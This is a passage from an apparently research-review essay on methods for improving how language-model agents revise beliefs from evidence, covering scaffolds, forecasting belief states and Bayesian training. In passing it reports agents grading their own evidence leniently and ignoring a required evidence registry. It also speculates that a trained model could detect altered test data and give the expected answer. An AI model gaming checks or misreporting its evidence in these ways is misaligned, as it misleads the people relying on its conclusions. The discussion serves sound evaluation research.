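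Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare the two agents' conclusions. The agent with the protocol tested its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't examined, but the planning agent's rules might have predicted them equally well. The study therefore shows that the protocol makes updates visible, but not whether it improves them.

Visible updates are still useful to someone who has to check the work. On one question, a textbook explanation based on electronic structure fell from 50% to 14%, and a refined version fell from 58% to 18%. The registry links each fall to the evidence behind it, a connection that would be hard to reconstruct from an ordinary trace.

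The bigger weakness is that the agent grades its own evidence. It decides whether a result is trustworthy, which way it points and how far the probability should move, and nothing compares that movement with Bayes' rule. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. If ten independent hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all ten would be true only 11% of the time. Many of the real hypotheses were built from one another, which makes the result less suspicious than that figure suggests. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too gently. They suggest having a second agent or a program check the evidence.

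A registry also can't make a model use it. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis, even though the system was built to stop agents from ignoring their evidence.

### A scaffold that improved the answers

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did compare answers. Its scaffold, EpiCompass, requires hypotheses that a computer can run, such as a formula for the force between two objects. After each experiment, EpiCompass runs every hypothesis on all the experiments so far and marks each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral. The model reads these marks and divides its belief among the hypotheses. It also chooses each new hypothesis from four candidates and reviews the whole record before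 giving its final answer.

On NewtonBench, where agents must discover altered laws of physics, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found the right law 46.6% of the time with ReAct and 60.9% with EpiCompass. On a set of enzyme reactions, EpiCompass raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 79.0%. Two other models also improved on both benchmarks, by 2 to 16 points.

Yu and colleagues also found that the agent recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief in 15.7% of NewtonBench runs with ReAct and 9.5% with EpiCompass. With 243 runs, the difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support also fell from 25.1% to 19.8%.

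To see which parts of the scaffold mattered, the researchers removed them one after another:

| Version | NewtonBench, correct | Enzyme reactions, correct | Error in simulated motion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also without the final review | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
| Also without the choice among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

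Belief updates account for most of the improvement on enzyme reactions, a small part of it on NewtonBench, and none of it on the third benchmark, where agents predict motion in simulated worlds. Removing the parts in a different order might have changed these shares.

The EpiCompass result is the best evidence against the claim that scaffolds can't help, although the setting was favourable because a program could compute what each hypothesis predicted. Models had the most trouble with this step in Gogleva and colleagues' work with artificial organisms. EpiCompass may work largely by doing the step for them, but a program can't do it for most web searches.

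### Written beliefs in forecasting

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a written belief state on 400 forecasting questions. The agent searched the web, and at each step it wrote a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. A control agent had the same tools and kept its full history, but didn't write down a belief state.

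Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, which is 50 for an agent that always answers 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The belief state raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4 scored 71.2 without the belief state and 0.4 points lower with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The improvements came mainly from prediction-market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the belief state, worse than the 81.5 it would have got by repeating the price. With the belief state, it scored 84.2, and its forecasts varied much less from run to run. Perhaps the agent had been overreacting to its search results, and the belief state helped by making it respond less to new evidence and stay closer to a good starting estimate. Murphy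 doesn't know the reason, and mentions better search queries as another possibility.

A written belief can also lag behind the evidence. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. In one run, the agent raised its probability to 65% after learning that the US president had ordered the change, then stayed there for several inconclusive searches. It had noticed signs that the site used fixed map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand, but it lowered its probability to 28% only when it submitted its answer. (The site did not make the change in time.)

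Murphy also tried replacing the model's judgement with Bayes' rule. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, $r_t(1)$, and if it were no, $r_t(0)$. The probability $b$ then followed from

$$\operatorname{logit} b_T = \operatorname{logit} b_0 + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and $\alpha$ shrinks every update. Ratings of 8 and 4 would move a belief from 50% to 65% with $\alpha = 1$, but only to 56% with $\alpha = 0.35$. No version did best with an $\alpha$ above 0.35, so the raw ratings were far too strong, partly because different searches kept turning up the same information.

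On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting estimates alone and 70.4 for the agent that wrote down its beliefs. Using the right formula doesn't help much if a model has to guess the likelihoods. The same concern applies to *INFOGATHERER* (2026), which uses a formal rule outside the model to combine evidence on medical and legal questions, but relies on a language model to estimate how strong the evidence is. It did better than other methods while asking fewer questions.

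### Training models to update

Researchers have also begun to train models to update their beliefs. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In their task, a simulated traveller has hidden preferences about price, stops, duration and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the traveller chose. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, on new sets of flights:

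| Model | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on the traveller's actual choices | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian program itself | 58% | 81% |

The original model learned nothing from the last four rounds. The program's guesses made better training data than the right answers, which is surprising because many of the early guesses were wrong. A likely reason is that the traveller's first choice depends on preferences the model can't know yet, so training on it rewards lucky guesses, while the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far.

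Qiu and colleagues found that the gains carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online. This transfer is useful because an exact Bayesian program for the shopping task would be hard to write. But all three tasks involve inferring somebody's tastes from past choices, which is very different from interpreting a spectrum.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this training had changed. The Gemma model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the Bayesian recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on actual choices agreed 69% of the time. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either model, which is correct because order doesn't matter under Bayes' rule here. When three of the traveller's choices were random, both models agreed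 with the program less often.

The researchers could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the models' activations. Transferring these estimates from the Bayes-trained model to the other one improved the second model's recommendations, though not to the level of the first. So the training seems to have given the model beliefs that it partly uses. The improvement can't come from writing more convincing updates, because the models output only a flight number.

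Another approach is to reward changes in belief directly. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play 20 Questions. After each answer, they measured the probability $b_t$ that the model assigned to the secret word and added a reward of

$$0.1 \times \max\left(\ln\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right)$$

The reward for a question that raised this probability from 1% to 4% was therefore about 0.14. A model with 4 billion parameters won 13% of its games before this training, 24% after training with only the usual rewards, and 34% after training that added the belief reward. The model trained with the belief reward also beat the one trained without it on tasks it hadn't practised, by 28.5 points on murder mysteries and 11 points on customer service.

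These results are clearer evidence of better questioning than of better updating. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters increased its win rate from 10% to 25%, but its belief in the right word grew no faster than before. The method also requires the right answer during training, and it ignores falls in belief, so it offers little direct practice in abandoning a wrong hypothesis. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) proposes a reward that comes closer to providing that practice. It scores an agent's stated beliefs about its surroundings against later observations, and doesn't score a belief until there is an observation to check it against.

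Better beliefs don't guarantee better actions, though. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by splitting the cost of a bad decision:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{from the belief}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{from the action}}$$

$L(a,p^*)$ is the expected loss from action $a$ under the correct probability $p^*$. The agent takes action $\hat a$, its stated belief implies action $a^{\hat p}$, and the best action is $a^*$. In the barium example, the correct probability of barium after a red flame is 29%, so submitting barium is wrong 71% of the time and submitting strontium is wrong 29% of the time. If the agent submits barium, the extra loss of 42 percentage points comes entirely from its belief if it still reports 80%, and entirely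 from its action if it reports 29%.

Sun and colleagues trained models with rewards for accurate beliefs, for good decisions, or for both. Rewarding only beliefs made them more accurate but didn't necessarily improve decisions. When only decisions were rewarded, they improved, but the stated beliefs did not. Rewarding both improved beliefs and decisions, and the gains carried over to decisions with unfamiliar costs. However, the gains depended on asking for beliefs and decisions in the same format as in training, which is a serious limitation for an agent that may never be asked for a probability.

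### Testing a remedy with altered evidence

A remedy works if it makes an agent's conclusions depend more on the evidence. Counting written updates doesn't measure this, for the same reason that rewarding good-looking traces is risky. Zhang and Li's changes to their biology questions come closer to meeting this standard. Agents followed reversed data more often when they couldn't recognise the genes, and said more often that evidence was missing when "insufficient data" was an option. The shuffled and noisy flight choices are the nearest equivalent in this section.

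The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol would be easy to test this way. Researchers could alter the results for some of the compounds by swapping the calculated energies of two crystal structures, then run the planning agent and the agent with the protocol on both the original and the altered results. If the protocol helps, the agent using it should change its final rule to fit the altered results more often than the planning agent does. Both agents should be allowed to report that the data look wrong.

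The test should also include results that favour no hypothesis, because a scaffold that requires a new probability after every result might lead the agent to change the number even when it has no reason to.

Trained models should also be tested on kinds of alteration they didn't see in training. A model trained on datasets with swapped labels might learn to detect the swap and give the expected answer without getting better at reading the data.
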